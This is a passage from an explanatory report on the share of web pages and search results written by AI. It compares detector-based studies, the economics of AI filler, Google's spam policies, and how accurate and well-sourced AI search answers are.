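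An earlier version, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used a single detector, from the software company Surfer, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. The three newer detectors wrongly flagged less than 2%, and Graphite's estimates fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points.

| Study | What it counted | Sample | Detector | AI-written share |
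|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, in any language | 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English, corrected for errors | 23.6% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | The dated pages in the same sample | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 35% |
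| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, one per site | Up to 10,000 pages a month, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram's commercial detector, uncorrected | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | New English articles | 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | About 50% since early 2025 |

All four studies used a detector from Pangram, and three of them thank the company for free access or research funding. Visokay et al. and Dolezal et al. state that Pangram had no say in the results. But a mistake that Pangram's detectors share could affect every row of the table. Graphite's results are somewhat reassuring because two other detectors, Copyleaks and GPTZero, showed a similar trend.

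### Why the figures differ

Comparable estimates differ most for English pages in Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote or edited 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026, while Bestvater and colleagues found 10% a month earlier with the same detector.

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other repeated elements, then left out pages with little text. Bestvater and colleagues gave the detector all the text on each page, so an AI-written paragraph surrounded by menus and product names may have scored too low to count. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag about 13% to 19% of English pages without this cleaning and filtering. The 10% figure is still below that range, although they say the range "brackets" it, so page preparation doesn't explain the whole difference.

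Bestvater and colleagues also used a more cautious detector setting, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the other study. Such a setting misses more AI text, and they did not correct for this. Their 10% is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of English pages with a substantial amount of text that are AI-written.

The matching figures of 35% are partly a coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues measured pages that entered the Internet Archive around mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues combined all pages dated since November 2022, including those from 2023, when far fewer people used AI to write. If they had looked only at pages from 2026, they would probably have found more than 35%.

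Graphite's figure of about 50% is higher than the 35% found by Dolezal and colleagues because Graphite counted every article, while they took one page per site. A site that publishes hundreds of AI-written articles can therefore appear many times in Graphite's sample. Graphite also included only pages with code that helps search engines recognise them as articles. Businesses that publish articles to attract search traffic have more reason to add this code than personal bloggers do, so the sample may contain too many of the sites most likely to use AI.

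Professional news articles seem much less likely to be AI-written than the average new article. Visokay and colleagues report that Jenna Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025 and found signs of AI use in about 9%. Most of these came from small local papers. The study's title, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, suggests that readers were seldom told.

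The studies also differ in what they count as AI-written. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article, so many texts are not clearly human or AI writing. When Visokay and colleagues tested essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI's help, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. So two researchers could report different totals even if they agreed on how people wrote every page.

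### Has the growth stopped or sped up?

Graphite says the AI-written share of new articles has levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues say growth across all pages has nearly doubled. Both could be right, because when half of new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of all pages keeps rising until it also reaches half.

But a steady AI share of new articles can't explain why the growth became faster. If an archive replaces a fixed proportion of its pages each year, its overall AI share grows in proportion to the gap between the AI shares of new and existing pages. Graphite's figures imply that between early 2023 and early 2025, an average of roughly 35% of new articles were AI-written, compared with about 6% of all pages. Since then, the averages have been about 50% and 17%. The gap has widened only from 29 points to 33, which would raise growth from 4.6 points a year to about 5.2,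 well short of the observed 8.1.

One likely reason for the rest is that AI writing has spread to pages that Graphite doesn't count. A roofing company can have AI write its entire website, including pages about its services and prices. Businesses can also have AI rewrite existing pages, which raises the AI-written share of all pages without adding new articles. Growth among small businesses and local organisations fits this explanation, though Visokay and colleagues did not measure which kinds of page caused the increase.

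Detector errors may have exaggerated the acceleration. Growth on pages with both English and another language rose from 2.7 points a year to 9.2. These pages make up a quarter of the total but account for nearly half of the overall acceleration. Open Pangram was least accurate on these pages, wrongly flagging 28.5% of those from before 2022 as AI-written. But growth on English-only pages, where the detector was much more accurate, also rose, from 6.7 points a year to 10.8.

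The simpler counts by Bestvater and colleagues also show faster growth. Open Pangram flagged 4.7% of .com pages in the second half of 2024, 6.6% a year later and 9.4% in the first half of 2026. Because these counts used the same detector, they can't rule out a growing number of false positives.

Counts of punctuation and words don't depend on an AI detector, but the results are mixed. On pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, em dashes, which AI models use heavily, rose from 4.6 per 10,000 words in the second half of 2024 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the rate for a set of words associated with AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose only from 23.6 to 26.0. More pages may be AI-written, or newer models may use more em dashes and fewer of these words.

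Graphite suggests that the plateau it found occurred because AI-written articles do badly in search, which it examined in a separate study, and publishers therefore stopped increasing their use of AI. More publishers may also be editing AI text enough to get past detectors. In that case, the number of articles written with AI could still be growing while the number detected stays the same.

### How AI-written pages differ from others

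None of these percentages measures how many pages are AI filler. Dolezal and colleagues began to study this by comparing the content of the pages in their sample.

They scored pairs of pages for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 means the same. The average was 0.070 for AI-written pages and 0.053 for the others. Both scores are low, as expected for random pages on unrelated subjects, but the AI-written pages were about a third more alike, which fits Ted Chiang's argument about repackaging. They were also much more cheerful, averaging 0.70 for positive wording, compared with 0.34 for the others. Subject matter could explain some of both differences. Adverts were already similar and upbeat before ChatGPT, so AI-written pages will be too if companies use AI mostly to advertise their services.

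Most of the Americans Dolezal and colleagues surveyed believed AI was making factual errors more common on the web. To test this, the researchers had a language model pick out factual claims from the pages and paid 50 people to check them. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims, and their pages did not contain fewer links to other websites. This is only weak evidence that AI-written pages are as accurate as human ones, because the comparison covered fewer than three years of monthly averages and could easily have missed a modest difference.

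### The forecast of 90% by 2026

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) repeats a well-known forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, and attributes it to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol was passing on someone else's estimate. Harrison's *Experts* quotes the report as saying that "experts estimate" that "as much as 90 percent" of online content "may" be synthetic by then.

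Pierznik (2022), in *We're all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight*, says the report drew on other books and articles, so the 90% figure probably comes from one of those. None of these accounts names the experts or explains how they reached it. The experts can't have relied on evidence of how people use ChatGPT, because the report came out months before ChatGPT use took off, as EMARKETER's *Navigating the AI content boom* points out.

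People who repeated the forecast often left out "as much as" and "may", which turned an upper limit into a prediction. They also applied it to writing, although Europol was describing synthetic media, meaning any media that AI has generated or manipulated. That covers images and video as well as text, and could include a real photograph retouched with an AI tool.

The forecast was far too high for text. If growth continues at 8.1 percentage points a year, about 27% of pages will be AI-written at the end of 2026. Even among new articles, where Graphite found the highest share, AI writes about half. The forecast could be more accurate for images and video, which none of the four studies measured.

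## Why AI filler is published and how often search engines show it

Publishers make AI filler because it can earn more than it costs. A page that depends on visits is worth making if

*expected visits × income per visit > cost of making the page*

The publisher has to guess how many visits a page will get over its lifetime, since nobody knows in advance how a search engine will rank it. The income may come from adverts or from affiliate links, which pay the site a commission for sending readers to a shop. Language models lower the cost of writing the page. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* puts human writing at hundreds of dollars, while Madler (2026), in *SlopShape*, describes the cost of producing one more AI text as close to zero.

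### When a page pays for itself

Suppose a how-to site earns 2.4 cents from adverts per visit, as in the previous section's invented example. A writer charges $200 for an article, and a language model produces one for 10 cents.

| Illustration (invented figures) | Paid writer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one article | $200 | $0.10 |
| Visits needed to cover the cost | 8,334 | 5 |
| Visits the article would need to have attracted without AI answers, if they remove 40% of visits | 13,889 | 7 |

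When an article costs 10 cents to produce, it makes sense to publish one on a question that only a dozen people will ever look up, and one on each variation of that question.

AI answers reduce the incentive to publish filler too. In the table, they raise the number of visits needed to break even by two-thirds for both kinds of article. But an article by a paid writer that would have had 10,000 visits now loses money, while an AI-written one that would have had 20 still makes a profit. If AI answers reduce clicks by 58%, as Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) estimates for top-ranked pages, the AI-written article needs ten visits instead of five. Filler may also lose a larger share of its clicks than other pages, because much of it answers simple questions, for which Google tends to show an Overview.

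Daniliants' *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* summarises an experiment with 2,000 unedited AI articles on 20 new websites. Google indexed 71% of the articles within 36 days and showed them in search results 122,000 times in the first month. By the third month, only 3% still ranked in the top 100. At the invented prices, the batch would have cost $200, the same as one article by a paid writer. If 1% of the first month's impressions had led to a visit, those visits would have earned about $29, which might not cover the cost of the 20 web addresses.

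Income per visit also varies widely. If a plumber gets a $200 repair job from one visitor in 500, each visit is worth 40 cents, about 17 times the figure in the table. Businesses like this have a reason to fill their websites with AI-written pages even without adverts.

### How Google tries to keep filler out

A search engine can leave a page out of its index, rank it too low for anyone to notice, or penalise it as spam. Recognising filler is harder. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* says that language systems can't detect a useless page from its content alone, because it may contain exactly the words someone searched for. Google instead looks for manipulative tactics, using automated systems and human reviewers. It keeps its techniques secret so that spammers can't work around them.

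In March 2024, Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explains that, while the previous rule was about automatically generated content, the new rule applies whether software, people or both made the pages, because it isn't always clear how someone produced a low-quality page. Google gives the example of using generative AI to make many pages without adding value. Site owners also break the rule if they spread such pages across several sites to hide how many there are.

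Madler, who works for the company Sitefire, thinks such policies are based on outcomes because paraphrasing defeats software that assesses a text by its words. In one test Madler cites, the detector DetectGPT caught 70.3% of AI texts, but only 4.6% after software paraphrased them.

Structure is harder to disguise. Madler compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 posts that five AI models wrote from the same briefs, using features such as the order of the points and the kind of evidence. The method scored 97.0 out of 100 at telling human posts from AI ones, and 96.1 after each model had reworded its own posts. A search engine might use something similar, but it would only identify whether a person or an AI wrote a page, and Google allows AI-written pages that help readers.

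Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its website. Spammers therefore value respected web addresses, and two other rules from March 2024 limit how they can use them. One forbids buying an expired address to exploit its old reputation, such as by putting casino pages on a former school's site. The other covers pages that an outside company places on a respected site mainly to rank higher.

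Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* called the European Commission's investigation into its anti-spam policy "misguided". After Google held discussions with the Commission, its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that in the European Economic Area, Google may now rank an outside company's pages separately from the rest of the site, but won't penalise them by hand as it does elsewhere.

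Sites that break the spam rules can drop in the results or disappear from them. Google also releases spam updates, which improve its automated systems. It lists one for 2025 (August) and four for 2026 (March, June, August and September). Google also pays people to rate its results, and in April 2025 it told them they could give the lowest rating to pages whose main content is AI-generated, according to PPC Land (2026).

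Outsiders can't easily tell how much this achieves. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms August Spam Update Is Complete* (2025) reports that early data from other companies showed muted effects. The August 2026 update hit some sites hard. GSQi, a search consultancy, describes an affiliate site that stopped appearing for more than 14,000 queries. A detector rated the long texts at the bottom of its pages at least 97% likely to be AI-generated. But GSQi chose sites that had lost traffic, so its cases can't show how many similar sites were unaffected.

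Google said in *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) that users would see 45% less "low-quality, unoriginal content" after its March 2024 changes. That figure includes the effect of work Google began in 2022. Google doesn't say how it identified such content or how much of it was left.

### AI-dominated websites in Bing's results

DeGenTWeb, by He and Govindan, gives the most detailed outside evidence of the AI filler that appears in search results, though it covers Bing, not Google. It classifies whole websites because a detector that often misjudges single pages can still be accurate across many pages from the same site. It counts a site as AI-dominated if language models wrote most of the site's informational text with little human input.

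DeGenTWeb takes 15 pages from each site, each with at least 200 tokens of English text. It removes menus and similar elements, and skips pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. The detector Binoculars scores each page, and a simple statistical model classifies the site using nine percentiles of the 15 scores, from the 10th to the 90th.

To train and test the model, He and Govindan used 10,000 websites archived in 2014, before people commonly used language models to write. They made AI-dominated versions of 1,172 of these sites by replacing the main text with text from eight language models. DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged about 0.12% of the human sites and missed about 1.5% of the AI-dominated ones. With only one page from each site, it would have missed about 15%. It also correctly avoided flagging nearly all of the 328 sites whose human-written text a language model had only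 polished.

These error rates don't apply to text from the newest language models. He and Govindan made 67 sites with an updated AI website builder in September 2026, and DeGenTWeb detected none of them. Their estimates of how common AI-dominated sites are should therefore be read as minimums.

In the Common Crawl sample that He and Govindan studied, 20.9% of sites whose earliest archived page was from January to July 2026 were AI-dominated, compared with 2.0% for the second half of 2022. These figures describe sites that were new to the sample in each period, not the whole web. Across all 117,069 sites in the sample, which goes back to 2020, the share was 7.3%. The 2026 figure is based on only about 2,800 sites. It is lower than the 25.0% found for the first half of 2025, probably because DeGenTWeb misses text from newer models.

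Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random how-to guides from wikiHow to find out how often searchers see such sites. The top 20 results for each title led to a total of 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough suitable pages to classify. DeGenTWeb classified 2,470 of these, or 13.6%, as AI-dominated. At its measured error rate, about 20 of those 2,470 should be mistakes.

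At least one AI-dominated site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries and in the top 20 for 63.5%. Each of these sites appeared 6.1 times on average, for a total of about 15,000 links. But that is only about 1.5 of the 20 results for an average query, or 7.5% of all results. The real share could be higher because more than two-thirds of the sites could not be classified. Among links to sites that could be classified, about 14% went to AI-dominated ones.

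Bing ranked AI-dominated sites almost as high as other sites, with a median position of 12 versus 11. But this comparison covers only sites that reached the top 20. If Bing had ranked thousands of AI-dominated sites at position 50, or left them out of its index, He and Govindan would not have seen them.

Two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites in Bing's results had web addresses that were already in use before 2023. Some had changed completely. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. About a third of these older addresses had been practically unused before ChatGPT or had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022, compared with about 6% for other sites.

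Most of the rest seem to have been active websites that switched to AI. On 883 of them, Binoculars flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of later pages. Sites that switched also published faster. The typical one had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages as before, while the typical site without much AI text had 0.7 times as many.

### Who runs these websites

He and Govindan studied how 10,070 AI-dominated sites from Bing and Common Crawl make money. About 36% belonged to service businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, and 29% were publishers. Only about 10% existed mainly for affiliate links or search traffic. Many of these sites may not be filler, since a page with a plumber's prices and phone number can be useful even if AI wrote it.

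Personal and organisational sites made up about 2% of the AI-dominated group but 20% of the other sites. The researchers He and Govindan suggest that the owners of such sites have nothing to gain from publishing AI text or don't want to risk their reputations.

The AI-dominated sites relied more on passing visitors. AdSense, Google's advertising service, appeared on 16.9% of them and 12.1% of other sites. They were less likely than other sites to use advertising services that accept only high-quality sites or that use more advanced auctions to raise prices (3.7% against 6.3%), and less likely to ask for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%). This fits the break-even condition, because a page that costs 10 cents can make a profit even if none of its readers come back.

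AI-dominated sites appear to share an owner more often than other sites do, judging by their AdSense IDs. An AdSense account has the same ID on every site where it earns money. Among sites with an AdSense ID or an affiliate tag, 17.3% of the AI-dominated ones shared an AdSense ID with another site, compared with 8.8% of the others.

The largest group had 18 sites and more than 290,000 articles. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. At the illustrative prices, the articles would have cost $58 million with paid writers and $29,000 with a language model. With the language model, the owner would need only about four visits per article to break even.

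Another group of 32 almost identical sites had no adverts or affiliate links, but linked to websites that pay a Russian network called SAPE to raise their search rankings. Pages like these can make money without human readers, as long as search engines count the links.

### Graphite's study of Google

Graphite's results for Google sound much more reassuring, since it found that people had written 86% of the articles that rank there. In June 2025, it collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in ten subject areas and checked the English-language articles with Surfer's detector, which classed the other 14% as mostly AI-generated.

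The AI-written articles also tended to rank lower, making up only 7% of articles in first place and a larger share below tenth place. Graphite then compared one randomly chosen article of each kind for search terms that returned both. The human-written ones ranked higher on average, and the difference was too consistent to be chance, but Graphite doesn't say how large it was.

The true AI share may be even lower, because Surfer's detector mislabels 4.2% of human-written articles as AI-generated. Axios notes that it missed only 0.6% of the AI-written articles in Graphite's tests. If the detector made the same errors here, the corrected share would be about 10% overall instead of 14%, and about 3% in first place instead of 7%. But Graphite measured the miss rate only on articles it had generated with GPT-4o, so the true shares could be higher than measured if the detector missed more AI text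 in real search results.

Ahrefs found less of a disadvantage for AI-written pages. In *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings (600,000 Pages Analyzed)*, Ong (2025) analyzed the top 20 Google results for 100,000 search terms. Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Study Finds No Evidence Google Penalizes AI Content* reports that the correlation between the share of AI text on a page and its Google ranking was close to zero. Search Engine Roundtable's *Be Careful With Google When Publishing AI Content* (2025) reports that about 86.5% of the pages contained some AI text, but only 4.6% were entirely AI-written. It also warns that many sites that overdid AI content later lost their rankings.

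A second Ahrefs study covered 331,000 pages. EMARKETER's *Google’s rankings prioritize quality, suggesting AI origins aren’t highly important* reports the study's findings that 17.8% of the pages in Google's top three were more than half AI-written, and that Google had indexed 49.3% of pages with little AI text and 40.3% of those with the most. Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* adds that pages with low or moderate AI content got two to three times as many impressions as those with more. Worse writing may explain this gap, as one of the researchers believes, but pages full of AI text could also be newer or belong to less popular sites.

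| Study | Search results | What counts as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Govindan | Bing, top 20, how-to queries, 2025 | Sites with mostly AI text | 13.6% of classified sites |
| Graphite | Google, first two pages, ten subjects, June 2025 | Articles with mostly AI text | 14% of articles |
| Ong | Google, top 20, random search terms, 2025 | Pages with only AI text | 4.6% of pages |
| Ahrefs | Google, top three, 2026 | Pages with mostly AI text | 17.8% of pages |

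### Why Bing and Google seem so different

The figures of 43.8% for Bing and 86% for Google seem to conflict mainly because they count different things. He and Govindan found at least one AI-dominated site in the top ten for 43.8% of queries, while Graphite found that people wrote 86% of individual articles. The remaining 14%, attributed to AI, is about the same as the AI-dominated share of classified sites in Bing. If 14% of results were AI-written and scattered at random, about 78% of top tens would contain at least one.

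The two 14% figures are also less comparable than they look, because Graphite counts articles while He and Govindan count sites. An AI-written article on a mostly human-written site counts towards Graphite's total but not theirs.

The search engine could still make a difference, because Bing has been worse than Google at keeping out spam. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) classed 23% of the most common sites in Bing's results as spam, compared with 9% in Google's, in product searches from 2022 and 2023. This might be why AI-written articles ranked lower in Graphite's study while AI-dominated sites ranked about as well as others in Bing. But Ong found almost no relationship on Google either, so the search engine doesn't fully explain the difference.

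The type of query also matters. In Graphite's data, the share of articles that the detector confidently classed as AI ranged from 4.5% for food to 14.1% for productivity, while He and Govindan searched only for how-to guides. The studies also used different detectors. Running the same queries through both search engines and checking the results with the same detector would separate these explanations, but nobody has yet done so.

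None of the studies shows how much AI filler Google removes. Graphite found that AI wrote 14% of the articles in search results, and estimates that it writes about half of new articles. The difference doesn't show that Google filters out AI articles, because search results include many older articles. If 28% of the articles in the results were recent, and AI had written half of those and none of the older ones, the share would be 14% without any filtering. To measure the filtering, Graphite would have to compare articles of the same age.

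### Whether searchers are worse off

Bevendorff and colleagues tested complaints about low-quality search results by looking at product reviews. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches such as "best headphones", first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They used Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results.

Affiliate links appeared on 29% of the pages from Google and 42% of those from Bing, but on only 2.35% of pages in a large archive of popular websites. Some of that gap is expected, because people who write product reviews often earn commissions. However, when the researchers ran a basic search engine on the same archive, only 18% of the pages it returned had affiliate links. Pages near the top of the commercial search results also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average than those further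 down.

Bevendorff and colleagues give a mixed answer to whether Google is getting worse. Google's updates removed some spam sites, but affiliate pages slowly became more common again between updates. By the end of the year, Google had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and Bing had cut the number of affiliate links on its most heavily loaded pages by almost 70%. The pages' vocabulary became less varied on all three search engines, which the researchers treat as a sign of declining quality.

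They suspected that AI had written some of the pages but didn't test for it. Their first results predate ChatGPT's launch, so AI can't have created the problem they describe, though it makes such pages cheaper to produce. Repetitive wording is also only an indirect measure of quality. A well-written review of headphones the author never tried might score better than a plain list of headphones with accurate test results.

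In a later study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) found little change in the quality of Google's results. They took 1.4 million queries from social media posts, ran them in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024, and scored the results using existing quality ratings of websites. The average score rose by about 1%, from 0.782 to 0.792, even though only about a third of the pages for a typical query stayed the same between rounds.

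Google completed three core updates, which are broad changes to its rankings, and two spam updates in that time. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the updates had no large effect on average quality. This makes it less likely that searchers saw a dramatic improvement. It doesn't disprove Google's claim of 45% less low-quality content, because that claim is about unoriginal pages and includes work from before October 2023.

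The ratings would also miss some of the harm AI filler can do. They apply to whole websites, so a respected site that replaced its writers with a language model would keep its good score. An average can also hide serious problems on a few subjects. Robertson and colleagues' models classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of result pages as dominated by low-quality sources, often for searches about conspiracy theories. Google had put a quality warning on some of these pages. By September 2024 the warnings had disappeared, but many of the poor results remained.

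The data end in September 2024, and AI text has spread considerably since then. The available studies of this later period, which matters most, mainly measure whether people or AI wrote the pages. He and Govindan say that AI-dominated sites may make searching worse if they contain invented or copied material, but they did not check how many do. Search Engine Journal points out that the Ahrefs studies didn't assess originality or factual accuracy either. Agarwal and Sen's participants rated their satisfaction with Google in early 2026, but without similar ratings from earlier years, nobody can tell whether satisfaction has fallen.

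An experiment could test for harm directly by giving one group the ordinary results and another the same results without AI filler, then checking which group found correct answers faster. A browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's could do this for real searches. Large-scale measurement from outside Google may become harder. According to press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google has been sending altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings since September 2026. Ahrefs estimates that this affects 5% to 20% of the results pages such programs collect, depending on the provider.

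## What AI answers draw on, including AI-written pages

An AI system that answers from retrieved web pages can replace a visit to a website only if it finds pages that contain the answer and reports them correctly. Low-value AI-written pages can therefore make the answers worse, as well as the search results. Researchers have to measure accuracy and sourcing separately, because an answer can be true even though the cited pages don't support it, or false because it accurately repeats a page that is wrong.

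### Different pages from the links below

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and put the same queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can search the web. Google showed an Overview for 51.5% of the 5,000 queries from a general sample of real searches, but only 8.1% of a separate set of trending queries. Xu and colleagues also used trending queries, so their overall rate of 13.7% probably far understates how often Overviews appear in ordinary searches.

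Grossman and colleagues compared the sources in two lists by dividing the number of pages they shared by the number of distinct pages across both. The average for Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18, which is the score for two lists of ten pages that share three. Overviews and Gemini overlapped even less, at 0.11, although Google makes both.

Chance explains little of this. When the researchers ran the same query twice, the score was 0.66 for Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary results. But a different list isn't necessarily worse. On a related measure that gives more weight to top-ranked results, Google's ordinary results had less in common with Bing's than with Google's own AI answers.

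Xu and colleagues compared websites instead of individual pages. On average, 31.5% of the sites cited in an Overview were among the first five results, and 29.8% were not on the first page. Query fan-out probably accounts for part of this, because a page can rank well in one of the extra searches Google runs in the background.

### How reputable the cited sites are

Xu and colleagues rated websites on a 0-to-1 scale that combines several sets of expert and public judgments of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. Whether Overviews scored higher depended on how far down the page the comparison went.

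| Ordinary results included | Average score, sites cited in the Overview | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The first page averaged about 32 links, and half of them led to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews. Most people click near the top, where the ordinary results were slightly more reputable. The ratings cover only 60% of the Overview links and 49% of the others, so they leave out many company websites.

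Aral and colleagues found the opposite in 2024 and 2025, with Overviews citing more low-credibility sites than ordinary search did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier ratings were too coarse. That can't be the whole explanation, because their result stayed the same when they switched to ratings from the organisation that produced the earlier ones, Media Bias/Fact Check. The choice of queries may matter more, since trending topics bring up many social media posts, which lower the average for the ordinary results.

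The studies also disagree about small websites. Aral and colleagues found that Overviews favoured the 1,000 most visited sites. Grossman and colleagues found that one of the 1,000 most popular sites came first for 52.7% of queries in ordinary results, but for 40.0% in Overviews. The two studies used different queries, and Google may also have changed how it selects sources between them.

For questions about American politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in Overviews had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. The difference between Overviews and ordinary results is too small to worry about, especially as only about half of the sources had a rating.

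The evidence on health is less favourable. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The Overviews cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

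The cited pages also scored lower than the top five results on four of six credibility criteria. The criteria include naming a qualified author, giving dates and disclosing who paid for the page. A page that meets all of them can still give bad advice, but without this information readers have less basis for judging the advice.

### Whether the cited pages support the answers

Most claims in Overviews appear in their sources, though estimates vary widely. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the full text of the cited pages. They counted 11.0% of the claims as unsupported: 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the sources disagreed with each other.

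That 11.0% is probably too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. If all the unsupported claims in Overviews that cite such sites were in fact backed by them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also cause errors, because the page may have changed before the researchers downloaded it.

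Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran a harsher test for The New York Times using SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. According to Search Engine Land, Overviews gave the correct answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google switched from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3 between those dates.

The Decoder reports that, over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. In the later test, Oumi found that 39% of Overviews were both correct and supported in every detail, and that 67% of individual claims were supported.

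Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would count a fact two paragraphs further down the same page as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection also weakens Search Engine Land's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which applies the error rate for hard trivia to all Google searches, including those that don't produce an Overview.

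| Study | Questions | What the researchers checked against | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries, March and April 2026 | Full text of all cited pages | 89% of claims |
| Oumi | Difficult factual questions, early 2026 | Passages that the links pointed to | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Pages cited for each statement | 57% of cited statements |

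The last row allows for errors made by the checking software. A further 20.8% of all statements in the health Overviews were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

In Xu and colleagues' study, 95% of claims about health were supported, the highest share of any subject, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews on trending topics. Agnoli and colleagues used questions written to test chatbots, with a median length of 31 words. Google gave no sources for 6.4% of the low-risk questions and 17.6% of the high-risk ones, such as those about possible emergencies. A two-word search about a trending illness is therefore likely to get a better-sourced answer than a detailed description of a frightening symptom.

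Doctors had written a marking scheme for each of these questions, and Agnoli and colleagues had a language model apply it. The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. A short summary will inevitably lose points for leaving things out. For some questions, the doctors had listed a particular inaccurate or dangerous claim to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions made such a claim, which is harder to excuse.

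Citing better websites may not help much. Xu and colleagues found little relation between how reputable an Overview's sources were and how well those sources supported its claims. In the health study, an Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. Readers are also unlikely to catch the errors. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which links made people trust AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

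Sometimes one bad page is enough to produce a false answer. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues searched for who had won, and the Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account included that result. A person presumably wrote the post, but an AI-written page with a made-up fact could cause the same kind of error.

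### AI-written pages among the sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, checked how often four AI services cite AI-written pages. They entered 712 questions (280 about the environment, 257 about health and 175 about politics) into ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, using each service's ordinary website. The services cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram's commercial detector classed about 16% of those 19,154 pages as AI-written.

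| Service | AI-written share of cited pages |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

Copilot's result may be related to Bing, which Microsoft also runs and which let through more spam than Google in Bevendorff and colleagues' study. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't test this. The gap between ChatGPT and the others may also be smaller than it looks, because ChatGPT's 7.3% appears to be a share of all the pages it cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract.

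AI-written pages made up 16.3% of the pages cited for health questions, 13.3% for environmental questions and 11.1% for political questions. These figures average less than 16% because they, too, are shares of all cited pages. Answers to environmental questions cited the most AI-written pages, but only because they had the most citations overall.

The true shares are probably higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news, and it did not flag 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among the cited pages, the overall share would be about 23%. Some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, though, so the detector's true miss rate may be lower.

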